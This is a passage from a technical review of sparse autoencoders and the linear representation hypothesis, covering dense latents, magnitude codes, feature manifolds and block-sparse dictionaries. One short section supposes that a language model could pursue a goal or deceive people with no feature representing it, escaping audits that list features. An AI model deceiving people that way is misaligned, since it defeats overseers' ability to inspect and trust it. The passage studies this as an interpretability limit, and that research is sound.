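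*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* also concedes that a basis of true features might offer only a mild advantage over ordinary classifiers. A failure on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the latents are not the model's features. It is stronger evidence against their usefulness, since a linear probe detects harmful requests better, whatever the reason. A reply to the commenter made this point and added that SAEs are much less useful in practice if they faithfully capture the model's own concepts but those are not the concepts people want.

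Success on a task also needs to be compared with baselines before it counts as evidence for true features. A trained SAE scored 0.72 on one-latent classification, but an SAE with uniformly random dictionary directions scored 0.67. If a classifier using a few latents generalised better than every dense classifier and every partly random SAE, the learned latents would probably match something real in the model, because it is hard to see what else would explain the advantage.

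### Discovering unknown concepts

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* responds to results like these by arguing that SAEs are poorly suited to acting on concepts researchers can already name, but can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. A supervised probe cannot do this by itself, because someone has to choose its labels first.

The question-mark latent is a small example. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* gives another, from a dataset of human-written and machine-written texts. A latent that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82, which led the researchers to notice that the machine-written texts more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space. They later found the same flaw in the dataset without an SAE, by running an ordinary probe on 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at where it responded most.

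Subhash and Josh still thought that SAEs made such flaws easier to find, partly because tools for browsing latents already exist. They also expected the ordinary method to miss an accidental pattern that was only the second or third most relevant in a dataset. This advantage is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how many real problems people find with each method in the same amount of time.

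Finding something new in this way does not show that the latent is a feature of the model. The discoveries about question marks and full stops concern the datasets, and would still be correct if the model ignored punctuation. Smith and colleagues point out that researchers could use SAEs on one model to check data intended for another. A commenter on their post compared SAEs with clustering, which often gives a useful first look at data but draws boundaries in odd places that people later have to correct.

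Another commenter on the same post, Sam Marks, argued that the main value may lie between discovery and classification. On the biographies of professors and nurses, for example, researchers without data that separates gender from profession cannot train a probe for gender alone, but they can look through the latents and remove those that seem to concern gender. Marks acknowledged that deleting some of the words also works well there. That makes the demonstration less impressive, but it doesn't affect the argument for cases without such a shortcut.

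To learn about the model itself, a researcher would have to use latents to predict the model's behavior. One commenter imagined an SAE with a latent for "schmarmful intent", the model's own slightly different version of harmful intent. This latent would do worse than a probe at matching human labels, but it might be better at predicting which requests the model refuses. The commenter suggested testing whether latents can predict a refusal when the model has read only part of the prompt. Even if a latent predicted refusals well, researchers would still need to compare it with a dense probe trained on the same refusals. They would also have to change the latent's value to find out whether it affects the refusal or only accompanies it.

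## Why a model's concepts need not be sparse, linear or explicit

SAE training assumes that a model's features are directions and that few of them are active at once. If some features violate these assumptions, an SAE will miss or distort them however well researchers train it. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, makes the main conceptual case for doubting these assumptions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024).

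### Weak and strong hypotheses

Smith distinguishes two forms of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak form, some or many of the features a network uses are directions in activation space; in the strong form, all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Methods that look for directions can only find directions, so even many successes are little evidence about whatever else the model represents.

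Smith treats monosemanticity, the idea that each direction stands for one thing a person could understand in isolation, as a separate assumption. In a computer program that repeats a step ten times, the counter has an exact role but matches nothing in the program's input or output. A language model might keep similar internal variables, each along its own direction. The linear hypothesis would then hold, but anyone who judged a latent only by the texts on which it is active would call these variables uninterpretable. Conversely, a model could store recognisable concepts in a nonlinear form.

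It is also unclear what counts as one concept. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds. Smith imagines a model that stores coloured shapes using three directions for colours and three for shapes. A wide SAE could instead learn the nine combinations, as in Till's account of splitting. These would be easy to describe but would match no variable in the model. The meaning of a direction may also depend on the circuit that uses it. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that marked nouns as singular or plural in relative clauses, although the texts on which they were most active suggested narrower meanings.

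One proposed approach to AI safety is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. This approach needs the strong form because the list could otherwise be incomplete, and it needs monosemanticity because otherwise nobody could check every entry.

### Quantities that are active on most tokens

SAE training favours latents that are rarely active, yet trained SAEs usually contain some that are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether training creates these dense latents or they reflect something in the activations. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser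 latents, dense latents appeared as before. The density therefore comes from a particular part of the activations.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent cannot take negative values, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. One of the two will be active on almost every token. Gao and colleagues had seen opposite pairs in GPT-2 small and suspected that training had failed, with one latent cancelling false activity in the other. That doesn't explain Sun and colleagues' finding that, in some pairs, the active latent changes when the topic changes.

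Some dense latents track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Position is always relevant to prediction, for example to whether a full stop is due. Gao and colleagues found that the two densest latents in GPT-2 small also tracked position. One was stronger later in the text and active on about 40 per cent of tokens, while the other was stronger earlier and active on about 35 per cent.

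Removing another pair in Gemma made the model's next-token probabilities more concentrated. The effect was much smaller when the researchers held fixed the scaling factor used to normalise the activation, so the model seems to use this direction to regulate its confidence. Like Smith's loop counter, the direction has a role in the computation that is hard to guess from the texts that activate its latents.

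Sun and colleagues also found latents whose meaning seemed to change between texts. In one text, a pair of latents distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another the same pair distinguished healthcare from a press conference. Steering the model towards one latent of such a pair often moved its continuation towards the topic the latent had marked in that text. A language model compared the continuations with passages where the latents had been active. For the pair described above, it rated 4 per cent of cases unclear when the passages came from the same text and 71 per cent when they came from other texts. This is some evidence against fixed meanings, but a continuation will resemble passages from its own text anyway. The latents might also track a general property that is hard to put into words.

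The researchers explained fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse features. Even so, the results on position and confidence are good evidence that models use some quantities that are not sparse. These quantities still lie along directions, so the results also support the weak linear hypothesis.

### A thousand animals and fifty attributes

Interpretability researchers have debated a thought experiment in which every feature is linear, but no dictionary can give all of them the right values. Suppose a model represents each of a thousand animals as a vector in a 50-dimensional subspace whose axes are attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. Some circuits read the direction for an animal, for example to recall facts about elephants. Others read an attribute, for example to infer that a furry animal may trigger allergies.

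The problem appears even with two attributes and one animal. Let size lie along (1, 0), furriness along (0, 1) and "bear" along (0.8, 0.6). When the text mentions a bear, the activation is (0.8, 0.6). Its inner products with the three directions are 0.8, 0.6 and 1, so later layers can read all three values correctly. But multiplying each direction by its value and adding the results gives (1.6, 1.2), which is twice the activation. A dictionary can reconstruct the activation from "bear" alone, from the two attributes, or from all three latents at half their values, but not from all three at their correct values. Sparsity favours "bear" alone, which in the full example replaces about fifty active latents with one.

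One objection is that the attributes are the only real units here, because the model represents an elephant solely through its attributes. It would represent a small, furry, pink elephant the same way as a rabbit with exactly the same attributes. The reply is that the circuits for facts about elephants still read one particular direction, and describing them in terms of attributes would require fifty connections for each fact.

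In a variant of the example, the later layers of a network draw an animal using only its fifty attributes, without using a concept such as "giraffe". A researcher could make them draw a unicorn by choosing suitable attributes, even if the training data contained no unicorns. An SAE could still learn a latent for giraffes, as it did for deception in Heimersheim's strategy-game example. The variables that best support generalisation often combine freely, as temperature and volume do, and variables that combine freely can all be active at once. Nobody has shown that a language model stores animals in this way, so the example shows only that it is possible.

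### Codes that use magnitude

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as one claim. Linear representation means the activation is a weighted sum of feature directions, as described earlier. Linear accessibility means each feature's value can be read, at least approximately, by taking the inner product of the activation with a fixed vector. In the bear example, all three values are linearly accessible, but the activation is not a weighted sum of their directions.

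In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained networks that read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. The networks had to repeat a sequence of up to nine tokens, drawn from a set of 30. The smallest networks used one direction per token, whatever its position, and marked the position by magnitude. A linear solution would probably store each position in its own subspace.

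In a simplified version, the first three positions have magnitudes 1, 0.1 and 0.01, and the tokens a, b and c have perpendicular directions. The network stores the sequence "a, b, a" as

1a + 0.1b + 0.01a = 1.01a + 0.1b

To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest value, subtracts that token's contribution, and continues with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the next. Although the vector is a sum of directions, you can't identify the third token by taking the vector's inner product with any fixed direction.

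An SAE with one latent per token could reconstruct these vectors perfectly, but the order of the tokens would be encoded only in the decimal places of the latents' values. If the SAE dropped the 0.01, it would lose a whole token, but its squared error would rise by only 0.0001.

The researchers tested several accounts of the networks by editing the stored vector to change tokens in the sequence. The table gives the share of edits after which the network repeated the intended new sequence:

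| Form of the edit | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| One magnitude per position | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

Only the edit by magnitude worked in the two smallest networks, which solved the task with 95 and 97 per cent accuracy. But it also worked in the largest networks, where an edit based on a linear account worked at least as well, so its success alone doesn't prove that a network relies on magnitude. The evidence for the small networks is stronger because edits based on both linear accounts failed there and because the networks' gates closed gradually, as the onion account predicts.

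This is a clear counterexample to the strong hypothesis as a claim about all neural networks, but its relevance to language models is less certain. The networks were tiny, the larger ones found linear solutions, and Csordás and colleagues did not test transformers. They still suggest that language models might be similarly constrained, because they must fit very many features into relatively few dimensions.

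### Regions instead of directions

A second challenge to linearity comes from the thresholds inside a network. If one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(x − 2), their outputs are (1, 0) when x is 1 and (4, 2) when x is 4. Scaling the input has changed the direction of the output, so a direction can have different effects at different magnitudes. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) reports this effect in an image classifier, which labelled a picture of a cougar as a cheetah when its activations for the picture were scaled up.

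"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes describing a network by the regions, called polytopes, into which its neurons divide activation space. Each ReLU neuron is on for activations on one side of a flat boundary and off for those on the other. Within a region, no neuron switches on or off, so the layers that follow act as a single linear map plus an offset. On this view, a feature is a group of neighbouring regions in which the network does nearly the same thing.

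Black and colleagues tested three predictions. They expected small regions to have a single meaning even where directions had several, and most of the activation clusters they found did. They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but statistically significant in a trained network, and it grew in later layers. Finally, they expected scaling an activation to change the predicted class where boundaries were dense. This was only partly true, because many changes occurred at large magnitudes, where boundaries were sparse.

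The researchers also found that many directions in GPT-2 small had largely one meaning, and they were unsure whether the new description was worth the added complexity. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and nobody knew how to break them into parts that people could understand separately. The polytope description is also mathematically correct for every ReLU network, including one that uses only linear features, so its correctness isn't evidence against the strong hypothesis. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) pursues the idea further by decomposing language models' activations by their local geometry. A related problem is that a single direction cannot capture circular or curved representations.

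### Behaviour with no stored variable behind it

The most radical doubt is whether a model has to store a concept to act on it. Smith takes the argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who rejected the assumption that a system can model something only if some part of the system represents it. A chess player probably pictures the board, but choosing a move on the mental board is much the same problem as choosing one on the real board, so the picture cannot fully explain how the player chooses. The explanation must eventually end in processes that simply produce the right behaviour.

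A network could know how a knight moves in two ways. It might look up a stored rule and apply it, or it might have many circuits and heuristics that together produce only legal knight moves, with no rule stored anywhere. Dennett calls the second tacit representation. Smith's larger example is the chess program AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves. Some of its assessments can be read from the network, but if it picks a move because of a search 200 moves deep, there may be no variable that contains the reason.

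A language model could pursue a goal without representing it. Many animals behave as if they were trying to maximise their reproductive success, but they do so through many separate behaviours, without representing that goal. If a model pursued a goal or deceived people in this way, a complete list of its directions would contain no entry for the goal or the deception.

Of the three doubts, this one has the least evidence from language models. AlphaZero's search is ordinary program code outside its neural network, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights. In the comments on the essay, one researcher reported a large study in which steering worked poorly for many concepts, and took this as weak evidence that the model did not represent them linearly. The steering method may instead have failed to find directions that exist.

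In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that its title should have called the strong feature hypothesis wrong. The main reason was Dennett's regress. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, we still have to explain how the feature understands the concept. This is a good argument against treating a list of features as an explanation of how a model works, but a weaker one against the existence of such features, because a variable can affect later computation without understanding anything. Smith accepts part of this point and considers it more defensible, though still doubtful, to claim that directions are the model's main internal format, whatever they mean.

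### The case for sparse, linear features

The best evidence for linear features comes from experiments that change a model's behaviour. Garg and colleagues cite studies in which researchers steered language models by altering activations along chosen directions. In the discussion of the essay, Smith mentions two examples, a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude and a direction that affects whether a model refuses a request. These results show that later layers respond to such directions in recognisable ways. They directly support the weak form, but are little evidence about concepts that nobody has managed to steer.

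There is also a theoretical reason to expect sparsity. Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions d a model needs to store m features when at most k are active at once. If later layers can use any method to read the features, a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k) is enough. If they must read each feature with an inner product, then, up to constants that depend on the permitted error,

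(k²/log k) × log(m/k) ≤ d ≤ k² log m

The upper limit, a number of dimensions that is always enough, doubles when the number of features is squared and quadruples when the number of active features doubles. Linear reading can therefore support very many features, but only if few are active at once. Adding a threshold and an offset to each reading makes little difference.

If k features with value 1 are active along random directions in d dimensions, a rough estimate of the typical interference in reading any other feature is √(k/d). In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, 20 active features would cause interference of about 0.09, but 2,000 would cause about 0.93, nearly as large as a feature's own value.

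This argument shows that most features must be sparse if they greatly outnumber the model's dimensions and later layers read them linearly. Some features could still be dense. For example, a model could reserve 50 of its 2,304 dimensions for quantities such as position and use superposition in the rest. The argument doesn't apply to the network that draws animals, because that network needs only 50 variables.

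Defenders of SAEs reply that a language model is unlike that network because it does many tasks, usually only a few at a time. The height of an animal and the mood of a Latin verb rarely matter on the same token. So even if all the variables for one task are active together, they are sparse across text as a whole. A limited dictionary may also lead an SAE to learn the fifty attributes, because they need fewer latents than a thousand animals. This reply is plausible for rare tasks, but for common ones an SAE may still learn combined latents, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

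SAEs can also be useful if only the weak form holds. Smith distinguishes finding examples from giving guarantees. A researcher can find signs of worrying behaviour if the model represents some of them along directions, but guaranteeing that a model has no dangerous features requires the SAE to find everything relevant. In the later review, Smith describes SAEs as approximations that are valuable for exploration and debugging, not as a way to find the model's true variables.

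### What would count as evidence

These claims are untestable if "feature" can mean anything. Someone who finds a magnitude code could call the whole code one complicated feature and say the strong hypothesis still holds. Smith avoids this by defining a feature, for that hypothesis, as a direction with a specific function in the model. A mechanism that researchers cannot usefully describe in terms of such directions then counts against the hypothesis. The hypothesis allows nonlinear steps between linear features, so the nonlinearity of a transformer's feed-forward layers is not enough to refute it, although one commenter suggested these layers as a counterexample.

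Critics of linearity face the opposite problem, because a flexible enough nonlinear description can fit any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues studied a common test of whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. Researchers transform an activation with an invertible map, replace the part that should hold one of the algorithm's variables with the same part from another input, and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, for any network and any algorithm there is a map that makes the two match. In an experiment on the task with Mary and John, they achieved a perfect match even for language models with random weights.

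This objection is a reason to limit the maps researchers may use, but it doesn't show that models represent everything linearly. The magnitude code of Csordás and colleagues is less open to it than an arbitrary map would be, because the code has a narrow form and they predicted it from how the networks' gates behave. When they removed the part of their edit that let magnitudes vary properly with position, the edit's accuracy in one small network fell from 87 to 21 per cent.

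The strong linear hypothesis would be seriously weakened if researchers found a similarly simple nonlinear code in a large language model, showed that the model relied on it, and found that linear edits failed. If linear edits kept working at least as well as nonlinear ones in models of realistic size, magnitude codes would seem peculiar to small networks. Smith also noted that the strong hypothesis seems to predict that good enough SAEs should converge on a fixed set of features, but knew of no evidence for this even in toy models. Later toy experiments found such convergence under favourable conditions, but SAEs trained on language models still only partly agree on features.

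The case for dense features would weaken if researchers could replace the dense position latents with several sparse ones that each had a separate, predictable effect on the model. It would strengthen if the sparse latents had no separate effects while the dense direction kept its effect across many kinds of text.

Tacit representation is the hardest to test, because failing to find a variable doesn't show that none exists. A convincing example would be a small, completely understood model in which researchers could explain a behaviour without any internal variable for the concept it seems to involve. A commenter on Smith's essay asked whether someone could build such a model. Researchers could refute a claim that a particular behaviour is tacit by finding one variable that predicts the behaviour in new situations and reliably changes it when edited.

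## Features that are curves and surfaces

Some quantities do not fit well along a single direction. The days of the week repeat, so a line would put Sunday far from Monday, while a circle keeps neighbouring days together. A feature manifold is a curve or surface in activation space along which a quantity varies, and the position on it gives the quantity's value. An activation can still be a sum of a few features, but each feature adds a point from its own curve or surface instead of a multiple of a fixed direction.

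### Circles for days, months and sums

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to look for such shapes. They grouped latents with similar directions and examined the activations reconstructed from each group alone. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. A feature that combined latitude and longitude would fail this test if the two varied independently. The three GPT-2 circles ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 groups on a score for irreducibility.

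To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day is two days from Monday. They fitted a circle to the activations at the day named in the question, moved the activation to another day's point on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with an average. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Using the plane they had found from SAE latents also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, this raised the new answer's score above the old one's by 2.0 on average, compared with 2.6 for a plane fitted directly to that layer's activations.

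GPT-2 has the circles too, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months. Mistral and Llama read the starting day from the circle, but they do not necessarily find the answer by moving around it. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It combines the two numbers at layer 18, but the circle of months does not reliably appear at the position of the answer until layers 22 to 25.

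The sum itself lies on circles of another kind. A circle with period T places the number n at an angle of 360n/T degrees. On circles with periods 2, 5 and 10, the number 14 is at 0, 288 and 144 degrees. The number 4 has the same angles, so the model needs longer periods, such as 20, 50 and 100, to tell larger numbers apart.

Feucht and colleagues tested this account by copying part of the activation between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce February. Copying from the question about August into an addition problem tended to produce 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. They also located the number circles using only ordinary addition, then changed the angles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. The answers changed to match the new sum. This worked only when they made the circles ten times their usual size, which suggests that the circles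 do not carry everything the later layers use.

### Is the week a ring or seven points?

Engels and colleagues had some evidence that Mistral uses the space between the seven points on its circle for the days of the week, which the points alone would not show. The phrase "very late on Monday" moved the activation for Monday slightly towards Tuesday, so the circle may represent time continuously.

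*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it by similar amounts to clock times. When the model completed sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the ring, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours.

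Uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", most activations stayed near one of the two days and moved towards the centre as the sentence became less certain. When the researchers moved the activation around the ring in equal steps at layer 2, later layers responded weakly near each day and strongly between days. This pattern is harder to interpret because it comes partly from the model's scores for the names of the days. Together, the results still favour seven separate states arranged in a circle. Gupta and colleagues point out that days are already discrete, so a quantity such as colour might behave differently.

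### Counting characters along a curve

A character count can take many values. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. In one example, the limit is 50 characters and the current line has 42. Adding "tin" and a space would bring the count to 46, so the word fits, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51.

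Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions hold 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe also predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, so a good linear fit does not show that a quantity lies on a line. The researchers argue that a curve is a compromise, because one dimension would not keep nearby counts distinct enough and 150 perpendicular dimensions would be wasteful.

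Removing the six-dimensional subspace mainly harmed the model's predictions when the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, replacing the part of the activation in this subspace with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line. The researchers also found that some attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up with a similar curve for the line width, at a fixed offset. The inner product between the two is then large when a certain number of characters remain. This alignment is stronger evidence for a curve than the effect of removing a subspace, because the later computation depends on how the points are arranged.

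Their crosscoder, a variant of the SAE, represented the curve with ten latents. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters, another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges grew wider at higher counts. Usually two or three were active at once, and together they reconstructed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. A person reading one of these latents would learn that the line was about 45 characters long, but not that the model had a single variable for line length.

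### Reconstructing a circle by hand

A circle is simple enough to work out exactly what the loss favours. Take points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, centred on zero, and a dictionary of n evenly spaced directions in the same plane. If only one latent can be active, the best choice is the nearest direction. At an angle δ from the point, its best value is cos δ, which leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The largest possible δ is π/n, so

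worst error = sin²(π/n)

average error = ½ − n sin(2π/n)/(4π)

With 12 directions, the worst error is 6.7 per cent of the squared radius and the average is 2.3 per cent. Doubling the number of directions cuts the average to about a quarter, but no finite number removes it:

| Directions | Average error, one active | Worst error, one active | Lowest error, two active | Average sum of values, two active |
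|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18.2% | 50% | 0 | 1.27 |
| 7 | 6.4% | 18.8% | 0 | 1.07 |
| 12 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 0 | 1.02 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.7% | 0 | 1.01 |

With two active latents, the four directions along the positive and negative axes are enough. For example, the point (0.6, −0.8) is 0.6 times (1, 0) plus 0.8 times (0, −1). An ordinary encoder computes these values exactly, since each is the ReLU of the point's inner product with one of these directions. Adding more directions gains nothing, and any other pair of perpendicular axes would work equally well.

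The sparsity setting therefore affects how the SAE appears to divide the circle. Suppose the circle represents the time of year. With 12 directions and one latent active at each point, the SAE appears to have found 12 separate concepts, such as "around January". With two latents active at each point, it may have four latents, each active for half the year and hard to name. A real SAE has a limited number of active latents for all the features on a token, so it uses a second one for the circle only if that reduces reconstruction error more than using it for another feature would.

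An L1 penalty favours many directions even when two latents can be active. In the table, the average sum of the latents' values falls from 1.27 with four directions to 1.02 with 12. This agrees with Delisle and Tan's proof that the sum is lowest when every active latent points along the activation.

If the data are only seven points, as Gupta and colleagues' results suggest for the week, seven latents reconstruct them exactly with one active at a time. More directions then add nothing, and one latent per day describes the model well. The same dictionary can be misleading if the model has a continuous ring instead, so we cannot tell from the latents alone whether the model has seven states or a ring.

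### Capturing a manifold or tiling it

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, turn these two pictures into a general theory. They assume that an activation is a sum of points from a few manifolds, each lying in a flat subspace with few dimensions. An SAE captures a manifold if there is a small, fixed set S of latents for which

‖x − (sum of zᵢdᵢ over the latents i in S)‖ ≤ ε for every point x on the manifold

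The set has at most as many latents as the subspace has dimensions, which is two for a circle and about six for the line-length curve. Capture is a global solution because the same latents represent every point on the manifold, with values that change from point to point. In the local solution, called tiling, each latent covers one region of the manifold.

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an ideal sparse decoder captures a manifold if some set of latents of the right size spans the manifold's subspace, the reconstruction is accurate, and the dictionary's directions overlap little. The overlap condition is the familiar (2k − 1)μ < 1, where k is now the number of dimensions of the subspace. Their definition suits latents that can take negative values. Ordinary latents are never negative, so two of them cannot cover a circle centred on zero, and using four breaks both the limit on the size of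 the set and the overlap condition. An ordinary SAE could therefore represent a circle well and still fail the test.

Tiling also takes two forms, shattering and dilution. In shattering, the regions barely overlap and few latents are active at any point, as with 12 directions and one active latent. In dilution, many overlapping latents cover each region, and no small set of them accounts for the whole manifold. The researchers trained SAEs on artificial mixtures of 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres and helices. The SAEs captured the manifolds best at an intermediate sparsity. Allowing too few active latents caused shattering, and allowing too many caused dilution.

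Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs of five designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and studied quantities such as temperature, age, colour and the year. For each manifold, they picked the most useful latents one by one and measured how well those latents alone reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents passed the manifold's number of dimensions, so none of the SAEs had found a compact set. An SAE may need a pair of opposite latents for each dimension, which could explain up to twice as many latents as dimensions. It could not explain the other results, since individual latents were active over limited, overlapping ranges. In the case of the year, some latents tracked the last digit and became active every ten years, while others tracked the decade. The researchers call this pattern dilution.

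Another explanation for why SAEs disagree is that they can divide the same manifold among their latents in different ways. Comparing the latents one by one could then suggest that the SAEs have little in common. When the researchers compared SAEs of different designs, the latents' directions matched poorly, but the codes for points on a given manifold lined up well. This explanation applies only to features that really are manifolds.

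To recover a manifold from a trained SAE, a researcher has to find the latents that belong together. Engels and colleagues grouped latents by cosine similarity, which works when 12 latents tile a circle, because neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.87. It fails for the four-latent solution, where the cosines are 0 or −1. Bhalla and colleagues instead use which latents are active together. They record each latent as sᵢ = 1 if it is active and −1 if not, and fit an Ising model, borrowed from the physics of magnets:

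probability of a pattern ∝ exp(sum of Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ over all pairs + sum of hᵢsᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to be active together, given all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Latents that jointly span a manifold are active together, while latents that tile it are active on different inputs, so the method groups latents with a strongly positive or strongly negative Jᵢⱼ.

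These links clearly separated the manifolds for colours, days and temperature, with three latents for each. A simpler measure of how often one latent is active given another also separated them, but cosine similarity did not. The test was small, using only nine latents chosen with labels, but the method also grouped latents without labels and found a manifold nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call such grouping a workaround because dilution blurs the links between latents.

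They also moved activations between the average points for neighbouring values of several quantities, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that later layers respond to the direction of movement. It is weaker evidence that every intermediate point means something, because when Gupta and colleagues moved activations between days of the week, predictions changed smoothly if they intervened close to the output but in steps if they intervened early in the model.

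### What manifolds do to scaling

If adding directions always reduces the error on a circle, a wider SAE might use its new latents on features it already has. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) study this problem in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*. A rough model shows how serious the problem could be.

Suppose that every feature is a manifold of the same size, that one latent is active per manifold, and that the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i². With n latents on a manifold, let the error be proportional to n^(−β). For a circle, β is 2, because doubling the directions quarters the error. On a surface with m dimensions, the spacing between neighbouring latents shrinks only as n^(−1/m), so β is 2/m. The total error is lowest when one more latent would help every manifold equally, which gives the i-th feature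 a number of latents proportional to

i^(−2/(1 + β))

If all the features are circles, a million latents cover about 340,000 of them. If they are four-dimensional surfaces, β is ½, and a million latents cover only about 12,000 features, with nearly 290,000 of the latents going to the most common one. Reconstruction would keep improving with width in both cases, so a researcher who tracked only reconstruction error could mistake finer divisions of common features for new features.

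Whether real SAEs behave like this depends on the shapes of the features and on how many latents are active for each. When enough latents can be active, a fixed number reconstructs the whole manifold, and there is no incentive to add more. Gurnee and colleagues found similar character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, with some further splitting by line width, which suggests that the wider dictionaries were not simply dividing that curve into smaller pieces. The model also assumes that all features are manifolds of equal size. If many features were single directions instead, fewer latents would be wasted.

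### Blocks instead of directions

The most direct remedy is to group the dictionary's directions into blocks. *Structuring Sparsity* does this with block-sparse featurizers, which have G blocks of b directions each. For every activation, the simplest version treats the values in each block as a vector, keeps the k longest vectors, and sets the rest to zero. All b values in an active block can vary freely and can be negative. A circle then needs one block of two directions. The vector's length shows how strongly the feature is present, and its angle shows the position on the circle.

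The method follows from an explicit assumption about the data. Suppose each block is usually zero and otherwise takes a value chosen evenly from a ball, and the activation is the sum of the blocks plus random noise. The most probable code is then the one that minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active blocks)

When each block is a single direction, this is the ordinary trade-off between error and L0. Representing a manifold in full adds to an ordinary SAE's L0 for every dimension, so when L0 must stay low, the SAE does better to cover the manifold with many single directions. On this view, the loss should produce this tiling when it wrongly counts directions instead of blocks.

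*Structuring Sparsity* tests three versions of the block method on artificial data with 128 features, four of which are present at a time. Half the features are single directions and half are curved. The best-matching block explained 93 to 97 per cent of the variance in each feature's contribution. A TopK SAE explained 53 per cent when limited to as many latents as the feature had dimensions. This limit is fair for testing capture, but harsh on an SAE that tiles a curved feature with many latents, because it leaves out most of them. The data also follow the sum-of-manifolds model that the block method is based on.

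Real activations come without known features, so the paper compares description lengths, which Ayonrinde and colleagues had proposed for choosing an SAE. The number of bits per activation is

log₂(ways to choose k of G blocks) + bits for the values + bits for the remaining error + (bits for the dictionary)/N

where N is the number of tokens that share the dictionary. Take 8,192 blocks of three directions, with 16 blocks active. Naming the active blocks takes 164 bits, while naming 48 active directions out of the same 24,576 individually takes 497. But an SAE that tiles each feature with single latents would need only 16 active directions. Naming those takes 189 bits, and there are only a third as many values to send. The price is a larger remaining error, so the comparison depends on how much that error costs.

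The experiments used DINOv3, a vision model, with blocks of 1 to 32 directions, 4,096 to 32,768 blocks, and 8 to 64 active at a time. The researchers chose the permitted error by degrading the activations until other tasks suffered. Image classification and segmentation held up until about 20 per cent of the variance was gone, but estimating depth could spare only about 10 per cent. At the 20 per cent level, the results were:

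| Version | Block size with the shortest description |
|---|---|
| Perpendicular directions within each block, same weights in encoder and decoder | 2 to 4 |
| Free encoder and decoder | 1 to 3 |
| Penalty on the length of each block's values | Larger blocks than the other two, but with more error left over |

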